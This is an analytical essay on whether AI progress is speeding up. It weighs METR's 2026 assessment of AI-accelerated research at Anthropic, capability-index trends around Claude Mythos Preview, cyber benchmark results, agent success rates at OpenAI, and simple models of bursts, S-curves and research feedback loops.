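METR came closer to such a series in 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

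thezvi quotes METR's summary of the data it received. It included benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, sample tasks and answers, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and records of how efficient the company's training methods had become. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information as too sensitive. METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's internal systems and unreleased models, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out. METR could therefore analyze the scores Anthropic gave it, but this was not a new set of time-horizon measurements.

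The main scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the technical notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so AECI scores can't be compared directly with public ECI scores.

METR used these scores to estimate a speedup of 1.9 since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate mainly reflects tasks that are easy to check. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result is unlikely to reflect their hopes.

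METR guessed that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this highly uncertain and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae reports that METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little effort and a company does not speed up by the same factor as its individual employees.

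The date of the assessment also affected the conclusion. Anthropic had set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In its August risk report, which covered events up to 15 July, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said the public version of the report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

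### One step at Mythos or a faster trend?

If we consider only Anthropic's public models, Mythos Preview could still be a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. Todd warns in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a strong result like this is a single data point and might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company can't sustain.

Anthropic's own figures show why the unreleased models matter so much. Its eight leading models up to Opus 4.6 gained about 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview stood 5.8 points above that line. If this was a one-off step, later models should stay about 5.8 points above the old line. If the pace became 1.9 times as fast in October 2025, they should move further and further above it:

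| Date | Points above the old line after one step at Mythos | Points above the old line with a pace 1.9 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| July 2026 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| October 2026 | 5.8 | 12.2 |

The two explanations predict almost the same score for April. By October, their predictions differ by more than six points, or almost half a year of progress at the old pace. No measurement of the public models of early 2026, however precise, could have shown which explanation was right.

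METR's ratio of 1.9 alone also can't distinguish a single step from a lasting change in pace. If a straight line were fitted to evenly spaced models from October 2025 to October 2026, a single step of 5.8 points in April would appear as a pace about 1.6 times the old one, which is within METR's interval.

The change in the ratio over time is more informative. After a single step, the fitted pace should fall as newer models arrive, from about 1.8 times the old pace in July to 1.6 in October. Instead, it rose from 1.7 in Anthropic's technical report on its model Haiku 5.5 to 1.9 in METR's estimate, which was higher because it included newer unreleased models. The increase is small compared with the interval, but a lasting change of pace predicts an increase or no change, not a decline.

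Most of this argument rests on three models. The Indian Express identifies them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. According to Rodriguez, all three are better than any model the public has seen. But they are weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because they all came from Anthropic within about three months, probably share much of their data and training methods, and were scored on many of the same internal tests. If those tests suit Anthropic's recent methods unusually well, all three scores will be too high.

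Comparing unreleased models with released ones is fair only if both are dated the same way, and an unreleased model has no release date. If an analyst dated unreleased models by the end of training and released ones by their release two months later, fourteen months of progress would appear to take twelve, and a true ratio of 1.6 would look like 1.9.

The choice of public models also matters. Claude Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview but scored only one point above the old line. It does not affect the trend because Anthropic's fit includes only the company's leading models, and Mythos Preview was already ahead. This is reasonable for tracking how good Anthropic's best model is. But on a chart of every major release, Mythos Preview would look more like an exception, with Opus 4.7 back on the earlier trend.

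METR got ratios from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9, depending on its analysis choices, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean its models improved less afterwards than the 1.9 suggests. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would mean their scores exaggerate how good the earlier frontier was and the 1.9 is closer to the truth. OpenAI's internal index is growing only 17% faster than Epoch's public estimate, which is only weak evidence of a doubling across the industry.

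Together, the scores favor a lasting acceleration at Anthropic over a single step at Mythos. They are much weaker evidence that the whole frontier has doubled its pace. They also can't show how METR's time horizons would have changed, because the unreleased models have no published horizons.

Outsiders also can't check the strongest evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose which findings depended on removed information. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and people with full access did not all reach the same conclusion.

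Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Those are reasons to hide training methods, but a list of anonymous models with dates and scores on a few public benchmarks would reveal much less. Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis of its pace. If it also releases Models 2 to 4, or lets outside evaluators test them, METR could run all three on TH2 and plot them by the date their training ended, alongside Mythos Preview dated the same way.

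## Whether other measures show the same jumps

A model that is much more capable in general than earlier ones should also be above the trend on tests with different tasks and scoring. If it stands out on METR's chart only because of a few tasks or a scoring rule, its results on other measures should not be unusual. However, a test that earlier models had nearly mastered can't reveal a large gain, and two tests that share tasks can agree because the same error affects both.

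Claude Opus 4.6 doubled METR's record in 56 days but showed no clear jump on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Through Opus 4.6, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose along a nearly straight line. Its slope was 15.5 points a year when the line ended at Opus 4.5 and 15.7 when it ended at Opus 4.6. On METR's chart, Opus 4.6 was about half a doubling ahead of the pace since o1. By the rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling, it should have been a little over two points above Anthropic's line. That would be hard to see, since Anthropic treats a deviation of one point as within the error bars. The missing jump is therefore only mild evidence against a burst, but it fits METR's finding that four machine-learning tasks account for much of the model's lead.

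Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a better test case because its apparent jump was larger and it has results on many more measures. METR's estimate of its time horizon, at least 16 hours, is too imprecise to establish whether the jump was real.

### Eight months of progress in two?

Mythos Preview scores 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier AECI trend, which equals about five months of progress at the old pace. The larger claim, that Anthropic made over eight months of progress in two, comes from fitting a trend with a break in it. With the break at Opus 4.6, Anthropic got a slope of 67.4 points a year afterwards, 4.28 times the earlier slope, so two months at the new pace equal 8.6 months at the old one. The ratio falls to 1.86 if the break is placed at Opus 4.5.

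| Calculation | Months elapsed | Progress in months at the old pace | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance above the old line | 2.0 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
| Break at Opus 4.6 | 2.0 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Break at Opus 4.5 | 4.4 | 8.2 | 3.8 |

All three calculations put Mythos Preview well ahead of Anthropic's old trend. The steepest slope is the least reliable, because it covers two months and depends on a single new model. It implies a gain of 11 points over Opus 4.6, but the two scores on Anthropic's chart look only about 8 points apart. The forecaster who calculated the eight-month figure noticed the mismatch and thought Mythos Preview was more likely an outlier than the start of a faster trend.

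Converting the gain into a time horizon adds more uncertainty. If horizons double every three months, 8.6 months of progress is 2.9 doublings, enough to go from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87 hours. If the horizon doubles with every five points, an 8-point gain is 1.6 doublings, which gives 36 hours. Both estimates are compatible with METR's lower bound.

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored within about a point of the old trend line. This doesn't make the Mythos score a mistake, because Mythos Preview is larger than the Opus models and gains from its size as well as from the time that had passed. In *Claude Mythos #3*, a post in his newsletter thezvi, Zvi sees no break in the trend after allowing for size and time, but he does count Anthropic's ability to make good use of a larger model as a break.

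The two models' scores could reflect a one-time gain from moving to a larger model. They could also reflect a lasting acceleration that had not yet reached Opus 4.7, because Anthropic's researchers had little time to use Mythos Preview in their own work. The later unreleased models fit the second explanation better.

### Above Anthropic's trend but near the industry's

Marcus cites a graph by Ramez Naam to argue that Mythos Preview was not far off trend on ECI, a broader measure than METR's chart. Anthropic had not released the model, so outsiders couldn't benchmark it themselves. Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the scale of Epoch's public index. On that scale, Mythos Preview broke the trend of Anthropic's models but not that of the best models from all companies. Zvi summarizes the result as Claude models moving from well behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead.

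Both findings can be true. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's leading models had usually been four points behind the industry's best. A model 5.8 points above Anthropic's line would then be only 1.8 points above the industry's. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, that is about a month and a half of progress.

The conversion is uncertain. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes that the analysis is meaningful. Most of the scores on Naam's graph match the public scores, but the one for Claude 3 Opus, an older model, does not. An error of two points would still leave Mythos Preview ahead of Anthropic's own line, but it could change whether the model looks on trend or clearly ahead of the industry.

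Two versions of ECI can also disagree when nobody has made a mistake. Both use item response theory, which in its simplest form predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The method then looks for the one value of C that best fits all of a model's scores. The answer depends on the benchmarks, and Anthropic includes internal ones that Epoch doesn't have. Suppose a model gains ten points' worth of ability in agentic coding and two points' worth in everything else. An index that gives agentic coding half the weight would rise by about six points, and one that gives it a quarter of the weight would rise by about four.

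Benchmarks also carry less weight once models have nearly mastered them. In the standard theory, the information a test gives about a model's capability is proportional to s² · p(1 − p), where p is the model's expected score and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. A benchmark on which a model scores 50% is about 13 times as informative as an equally sharp one on which it scores 98%. A company with hard, unpublished tests can therefore measure its newest model better than outsiders can with public tests near their ceiling. But a company may unintentionally tune its models to its internal tests, which would inflate their scores on its own index.

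Zvi thinks Mythos Preview should be compared with earlier Claude models. Those models had weaknesses that lowered their ECI scores, and Mythos Preview probably shares them, so he considers it a break in the trend that the model caught up with OpenAI anyway. This is a good reason to expect more from Anthropic's next models. But the industry-wide trend is the better comparison for judging whether the best available AI suddenly improved, and the evidence of a jump in that trend is weak.

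Marcus also expects the techniques behind Mythos Preview to work best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Some of the results that Zvi reports are from other areas:

| Benchmark | Previous score | Mythos Preview | Fall in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench FigQA (reading figures from biology papers) | 75.1% | 89% | 56% |
| ScreenSpot (finding items on a computer screen) | 83% | 93% | 59% |
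| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 83.7% | 86.9% | 20% |

Mythos Preview's gains weren't confined to programming. On BrowseComp, it used 4.9 times fewer tokens than Opus 4.6, but each token cost five times as much, so the price was about the same. Expert humans score 77% on FigQA. Calling the gains jumps would require knowing how fast scores on each benchmark had been rising before. Anthropic also chose which results to publish.

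Marcus guessed that Mythos Preview would complete under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, of the tasks in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid online work. A score that low would support his view that AI is far from replacing whole jobs, but it wouldn't show whether the model was a jump, because it could still be far above the previous trend.

### Horizons in other domains

METR's July 2025 comparison of domains gives a baseline from nine months before Mythos Preview. On science questions, mathematics contests and several kinds of programming, the best models had 50% horizons of roughly one to three hours, which were doubling about every four months. On tasks done through a computer's graphical interface, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, by about 0.6 doublings a year.

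At four months per doubling, a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is 21 to 27 months behind. Horizons in several domains grew at similar rates despite very different lengths, so METR's exponential trend is unlikely to come only from its choice of tasks. But similar average growth rates don't show that the same releases stood out in each domain.

Cybersecurity has newer data. The UK's AI Security Institute first estimated that horizons on its cyber tasks doubled every eight months (a factor of 2.8 a year), and later every 4.7 months (a factor of 5.9). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A peculiarity of Anthropic's internal benchmarks can't explain this, because the institute uses its own tests and GPT-5.5 comes from a different company.

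One of those tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 can complete it too, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The institute rated GPT-5.5 the best model on individual cyber tasks, but it appeared similar to or slightly worse than Mythos Preview at carrying out a whole attack.

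The jump from no completed attacks to three in ten may reflect only a modest gain in ability, because a test with a pass mark can exaggerate improvement, as exact scoring did with ten-digit answers in the dispute over emergent abilities. If the 32 steps are independent, raising a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 96% raises the share of attacks it completes from 3% to 27%. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Zvi quotes, thinks hacking ability mostly improved continuously, because scores on Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking challenges, rose from 17% to 100% over eighteen months.

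Zvi accepts that the choice of test can make steady progress look sudden, but he thinks reaching the pass mark is sometimes what matters. For example, a company with weak defenses cares whether an AI can complete an attack, not how many steps it gets through. He also thinks underlying ability grew more than expected.

### Seven months ahead in cybersecurity

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, using a modified version of the ECI method, so its results depend less on any one pass mark. Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of a linear trend that starts in early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 is two to three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Neither interval includes zero, so both models were probably ahead of the trend, though the two intervals overlap.

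Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from large gains on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, and Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, in which models attack flawed programs on the Ethereum blockchain. ExploitGym counts only complete success. ExploitBench gives partial credit for up to 16 capabilities that an attacker can gain, and Epoch scored The Last Ones, one of the institute's simulated attacks, by the average number of steps completed. Since Mythos Preview made large gains with and without partial credit, a pass mark alone can't explain its lead.

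Epoch's index has two entries for Mythos Preview because testers had access to different versions. The early version, from partway through development, was very close to GPT-5.5. The April version, which Anthropic gave to its partner companies, was much stronger, and the seven-month lead applies only to it. In the institute's first tests, Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, but the April version did so in 3 of 10 attempts. METR also measured an early version, so its chart might have understated the jump even if METR had had enough long tasks.

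Older benchmarks also hid some of the difference between the April version and GPT-5.5. Both models scored near the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them, so some people concluded that they were about equally good. Harder tests published later, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed the gap.

The jump is clearest in writing code that exploits a known weakness. The evidence is mixed on whether the ability to find new weaknesses also jumped. Across 21 large organizations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so more searching could have produced the spike without a better model. In curl, which is heavily audited and had already been examined by other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.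 Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding weaknesses, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages are fewer false alarms and better judgment of which weaknesses matter.

Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, it scored 36.7%, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. A level jump would produce this pattern of a large gain followed soon by a small one, but two months is too short to rule out a faster trend.

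### Real work inside OpenAI and Google

Data from real work could show whether a jump on benchmarks also changes what people can delegate to AI. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates from company data that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. METR-style 80% horizons estimated from ECI scores are about six hours, or 41 times Google's figure, and about nine hours, or 33 times OpenAI's.

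In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, because an agent can complete some very long tasks with guidance and still fail one in five 16-minute tasks on its own.

The methods behind METR's horizons and OpenAI's success rates differ in several ways:

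| | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed set of self-contained tasks | Whatever researchers ask agents to do |
| Human time | Mostly measured, with estimates for many of the longest tasks | Estimated |
| Success | A program scores the result | An AI classifier judges the outcome, and OpenAI excludes uncertain cases |
| Human help | None | Allowed in the September figures, but not in the November success rates |

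Excluding uncertain cases can raise or lower the reported success rate. If an agent clearly succeeds on 40 tasks, clearly fails on 40, and has uncertain results on 20, its reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. Human help makes a larger difference. In the September data, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. If agents succeeded on 60% of such tasks and half of those successes needed help, they would have completed 30% on their own.

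Part of the gap between METR's horizons and Naam's probably comes from how well the estimators know the work. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who know their projects, the 5- to 18-fold difference METR found between outside contractors and its own staff could reduce the gap from 33-fold to between 2- and 7-fold. Naam accepts that familiarity could account for a factor of up to 10, but regards the rest as a real difference between benchmarks and actual work.

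A constant gap, however large, wouldn't change the shape of the trend. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's chart or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. The figures OpenAI published in November suggest that this conclusion depends heavily on using the 80% horizon. One can estimate both horizons by placing each range of task lengths at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing the type of curve METR uses through the two success rates.

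| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

These estimates are crude, especially at 80%, where the horizons are much shorter than the tasks used to estimate them. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he used more detailed data and adjusted the success rates. Still, the odds of success rose 3.6-fold on the longer tasks and 2.9-fold on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve from a slope of 0.69 to 0.46. The 50% horizon therefore grew at a pace not far from METR's 3.6 months per doubling, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. So Naam may be right that OpenAI's models are improving slowly at doing tasks reliably, even if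 METR is right that 50% horizons are growing quickly.

A change in what researchers delegate could also produce much of the apparent progress. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges this. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task and the share of monitoring rose from 20% to 50%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for August to October of 69% on communication, 58% on analysis and 43% on building research infrastructure.

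None of these figures can show whether Mythos Preview was a jump on real work, because Anthropic has not published comparable data. Google's data cover a single period, so they can't show growth. OpenAI has monthly data, but researchers choose different tasks each month and can start using internal models before the public release. A jump in the monthly success rate could come from a new model, a new kind of request or a change in how often people step in to help. To tell these causes apart, OpenAI could save a sample of real requests and run several generations of models on all of them, with no human help.

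### Which jumps are shared?

The table compares the releases that stand out on at least one measure.

| Release | METR's 50% horizon | General indexes | Cyber measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1, 2024 | Rose eightfold in under seven months | Faster progress on ECI and a mathematics index, but not on WeirdML | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Doubled in 56 days | Close to Anthropic's existing line | – |
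| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | At least a third longer than Opus 4.6's | 5.8 points above Anthropic's line, but near the industry's trend in Naam's conversion | About seven months ahead |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Not measured by May | – | Two to three months ahead |

The change that came with reasoning models in 2024 appears on the most measures. There is strong evidence that Mythos Preview was a jump in writing exploits and fairly strong evidence that it was a jump over Anthropic's earlier models, but only weak evidence that the best general capability available from any company jumped at the same time. Opus 4.6 stands out mainly on METR's chart, so its step looks more like scatter or an effect of METR's tasks than sudden general progress.

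The measures that agree on Mythos Preview's cyber ability are not fully independent. Epoch's index includes four sets of hacking challenges and two simulated attacks from the AI Security Institute, so citing both the index and the institute's results counts those results twice. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both use flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Several of the other scores come from the developers' own reports.

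A simple formula shows how much such overlap matters. If two measures have errors of the same size with correlation r, they are together worth

2 / (1 + r)

independent measures. If two indexes give all benchmarks equal weight and have half of them in common, r could be around 0.5, and the pair is worth only 1.3 measures. With a correlation of 0.8, it is worth 1.1. Epoch could check how much this matters by removing the institute's tests from its index and fitting it again. Some of the lead would probably remain, because Mythos Preview also made large gains on ExploitGym and SCONE-Bench, which don't come from the institute.

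Even if these measures shared no benchmarks, they would still test similar kinds of tasks. METR's tasks, most cyber benchmarks and much of ECI consist of problems whose answers a program can check. If a developer finds a better way to train models on such problems, scores on all of these measures can jump together without a similar gain on work that needs human judgment. METR warns that Anthropic's index could overstate improvement for this reason, according to Infobae. Data from real work could show whether gains there match the gains on benchmarks, but only if companies measured successive models on the same requests.

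## Why progress might come in bursts or average out

Some improvements to AI raise success rates on hundreds of tasks at once, and others help on only two or three. If progress comes mostly from many small, unrelated improvements, time horizons should grow smoothly even though each improvement arrives suddenly. If it comes mostly from a few large ones, horizons should grow in bursts.

### How separate jumps average out

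Suppose a model always fails ten tasks, and each month a new model learns to complete one more of them every time. The success rate on any single task jumps from 0% to 100%, but the average across all ten rises steadily by ten points a month. If models instead fail five of the tasks only because they lack the same skill, and they acquire it in month 7, the average rises by fifty points that month.

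| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate causes | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Five tasks share a cause | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |

The shared cause produces a plateau and a burst, although both series start and end together. Adding more tasks doesn't necessarily help. If monthly gains on any two tasks have correlation r, averaging n tasks leaves a fraction

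(1 + (n − 1) · r) / n

of the variance of a single task. With 228 tasks, as in TH1.1, that is 0.4% if the gains are independent, but 30% if r is 0.3.

On METR's tasks, one doubling of the horizon corresponds to a rise of about six percentage points in the share of tasks completed, or about 14 tasks if all tasks counted equally. If models solved those 14 tasks for unrelated reasons, the trend would be fairly smooth, but one new skill that let a model solve half of them would produce a visible jump on the chart.

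Broad measures usually combine many narrow ones, so one might expect them to be smoother. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, guesses that the top speed of Volkswagens is jumpier than that of cars in general, but she isn't sure this pattern holds. If rockets start behind other craft but improve faster, the overall altitude record abruptly starts rising faster when rockets take the lead, even though neither kind of craft made a jump. A new training method could have the same effect on the horizon record.

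The inputs to AI research favor smooth growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. In 2024, about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments, which can yield many small improvements. The training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

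Competition also spreads improvements out. If each of four companies makes a major advance every 16 months, at unrelated dates, one arrives every four months on average. The dates aren't fully unrelated, though, because the companies buy similar chips and copy each other's methods.

### When S-curves add up to a line

A new method often brings small gains at first, then rapid ones, then very little. This gives an S-curve, and a series of them can look like a straight line if each new method takes over as the last one fades. Suppose method number k adds

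H / (1 + e^(−(t − k · Δ)/s))

doublings to the horizon by month t. Here H is the method's total gain, Δ is the number of months between methods, and s sets how quickly each one matures. In the table, every method takes a year to go from 10% to 90% of its gain (s = 2.73), and H is chosen to give an average doubling time of four months.

| New method every | Gain per method | Fastest doubling time | Slowest doubling time |
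|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 doublings | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 12 months | 3 doublings | 3.3 months | 5.0 months |
| 24 months | 6 doublings | 1.8 months | 19 months |

If a new method arrives every six months, the curves combine into a nearly straight line. If one arrives every year, the pace varies by about a fifth, which METR could not detect with its current error bars. If one arrives every two years, the chart shows distinct steps. The line also stops being straight if one method contributes far more than the others, and it flattens permanently if new methods stop coming.

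In the year after GPT-4, horizons doubled only every 18 to 27 months, which resembles the slow phase of the two-year cycle. If growth in such a cycle was fastest in autumn 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, it should have been slowest in autumn 2025. But between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November, the horizon was still growing fast enough to double about every six months. If S-curves explain the record, they have overlapped more since 2024 than before.

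### Does the boost from reinforcement learning run out?

Early language models got most of their ability from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning used only a small share of training compute, so developers could expand it much faster than their total budgets. Some forecasters think this expansion produced the fast growth since 2024 and that its effect has to fade.

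Suppose, for example, that total training compute grows fourfold a year, while reinforcement learning compute starts at 1% of that total and grows twentyfold a year. Reinforcement learning's share rises to 5% after one year and 25% after two, and passes half a few months later. After that, reinforcement learning compute can't grow much faster than the total. If each tenfold increase in it adds the same number of doublings to the task horizon, the number added each year falls by more than half.

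If the faster pace faded, the earlier gains would remain. Doubling every 3.5 months for two years gives 6.9 doublings, compared with 3.4 at the old seven-month pace. If the old pace then returned, horizons would stay about 11 times as long as the old trend predicted, or two years ahead of it. On a log-scale chart, the line would steepen and then return to its old slope.

In early 2026, one commenter saw this pattern in METR's 80% horizons, which seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, climb quickly, and return to their earlier slope after o3. The 50% horizons don't show this pattern. They doubled every 115 days from o3 to Claude Opus 4.6, close to the pace since o1. If the 80% horizon estimates of 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 and about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview are right, the apparent slowdown at 80% didn't last.

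METR's November estimate that task horizons double every 3.6 months is only weak evidence against the predicted slowdown. If growth had slowed half a year earlier to one doubling every seven months, horizons would be only 0.8 doublings below the faster trend, which is within the error of a single measurement.

Developers could also delay the slowdown by making reinforcement learning more efficient or applying it to larger models. Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause of the faster growth, because Epoch AI could not separate its effect from those of the other changes that came with reasoning models. Each of those changes could have its own limit.

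### Did Mythos gain from a one-time increase in size?

By one estimate, 80% horizons doubled every 34 to 40 days between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. In a forum discussion of the estimate, one participant attributed the gain to a one-time increase in the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. He argued that a new training technique can lead to further improvements, but that nobody should expect another such increase soon. Another replied that developers could keep making models larger until they ran out of advanced chips.

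Both were guessing about the cause. Anthropic has said that Mythos Preview is larger than its Opus models, but has not published its parameter count, its training compute or a comparison that isolates the effect of size. Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, which is consistent with a larger model, but companies also set prices according to demand.

A rough calculation shows that size alone could produce a jump. In the data that Cunningham and colleagues use, models gain about 4.5 ECI points for each doubling of training compute. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend. If a point means the same on Anthropic's version of the index, that gap would require about 2.4 times the compute expected from the trend. A company whose compute grows fourfold a year could reach that by waiting eight months longer than usual before training its next large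 model. Steady growth in compute can therefore produce a jump if the company trains large models only occasionally.

One participant expected a model with 500 times GPT-4's training compute in 2028 or 2029, and one with 5,000 times in about 2031. If large models arrive that far apart, size alone would make task horizons grow in jumps, and smaller improvements would have to fill the gaps for growth to be smooth. Another possibility, also speculative, is that the Claude models up to Opus 4.6 shared one pre-trained model, and that Mythos gave Anthropic a better starting point for reinforcement learning. That would produce a jump followed by a period of faster growth.

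A one-time increase in model size can't fully explain Anthropic's progress, because its unreleased models had moved further above the old trend by October. Those models could have been larger still, but that is less likely given METR's view that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

### Bottlenecks and gains that run out

Better algorithms may need more compute before they make much difference. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

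C = min(A, T) · T

Here C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, capability rises to 100 as A rises to 10, and then stops. If researchers improve A further, to 40, capability stays at 100 until new chips arrive. If those chips double T to 20, capability rises to 400. An outsider would see a plateau and then a burst, even if the algorithms had improved steadily.

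Real bottlenecks are probably softer, but delays in building data centers could have a similar effect. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

AI could also speed up only part of the research. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI agents can improve only the second. If they double its efficiency, overall efficiency rises by a third. Two more doublings bring overall efficiency to 1.6 and then 1.8 times the original, and further improvements to that stage can't bring it above 2. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and less with the basic design of models, where tests require more resources.

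*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. The harvest speeds up at first, then slows once those branches are bare. A more capable model might reach the next branches, so a series of new models could produce repeated spurts. Whether these spurts merge into steady growth depends on how far apart they come, as with the S-curves.

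### When AI speeds up AI research

Better AI models can also help researchers find better algorithms, which lead to even better models. The strength of this feedback depends on how much further progress each improvement produces. In the simplified example below, outside inputs such as new researchers and chips add one unit of progress per round, and each unit from the previous round adds G more.

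| Feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G = 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.9 | 1.9 | Levels off at 2 |
| G = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Rises by 1 each round |
| G = 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.4 | Rises ever faster |

These numbers measure the pace of progress, not its level. If feedback (G) is below 1, the pace settles at 1/(1 − G) times its original value, so the slope of progress changes. Progress keeps accelerating without growth in outside inputs only if feedback is above 1, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

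They estimate what it would take to reach that threshold. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 ECI points. Judging by past data, doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. So the loop sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 points is enough to double effective research effort, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

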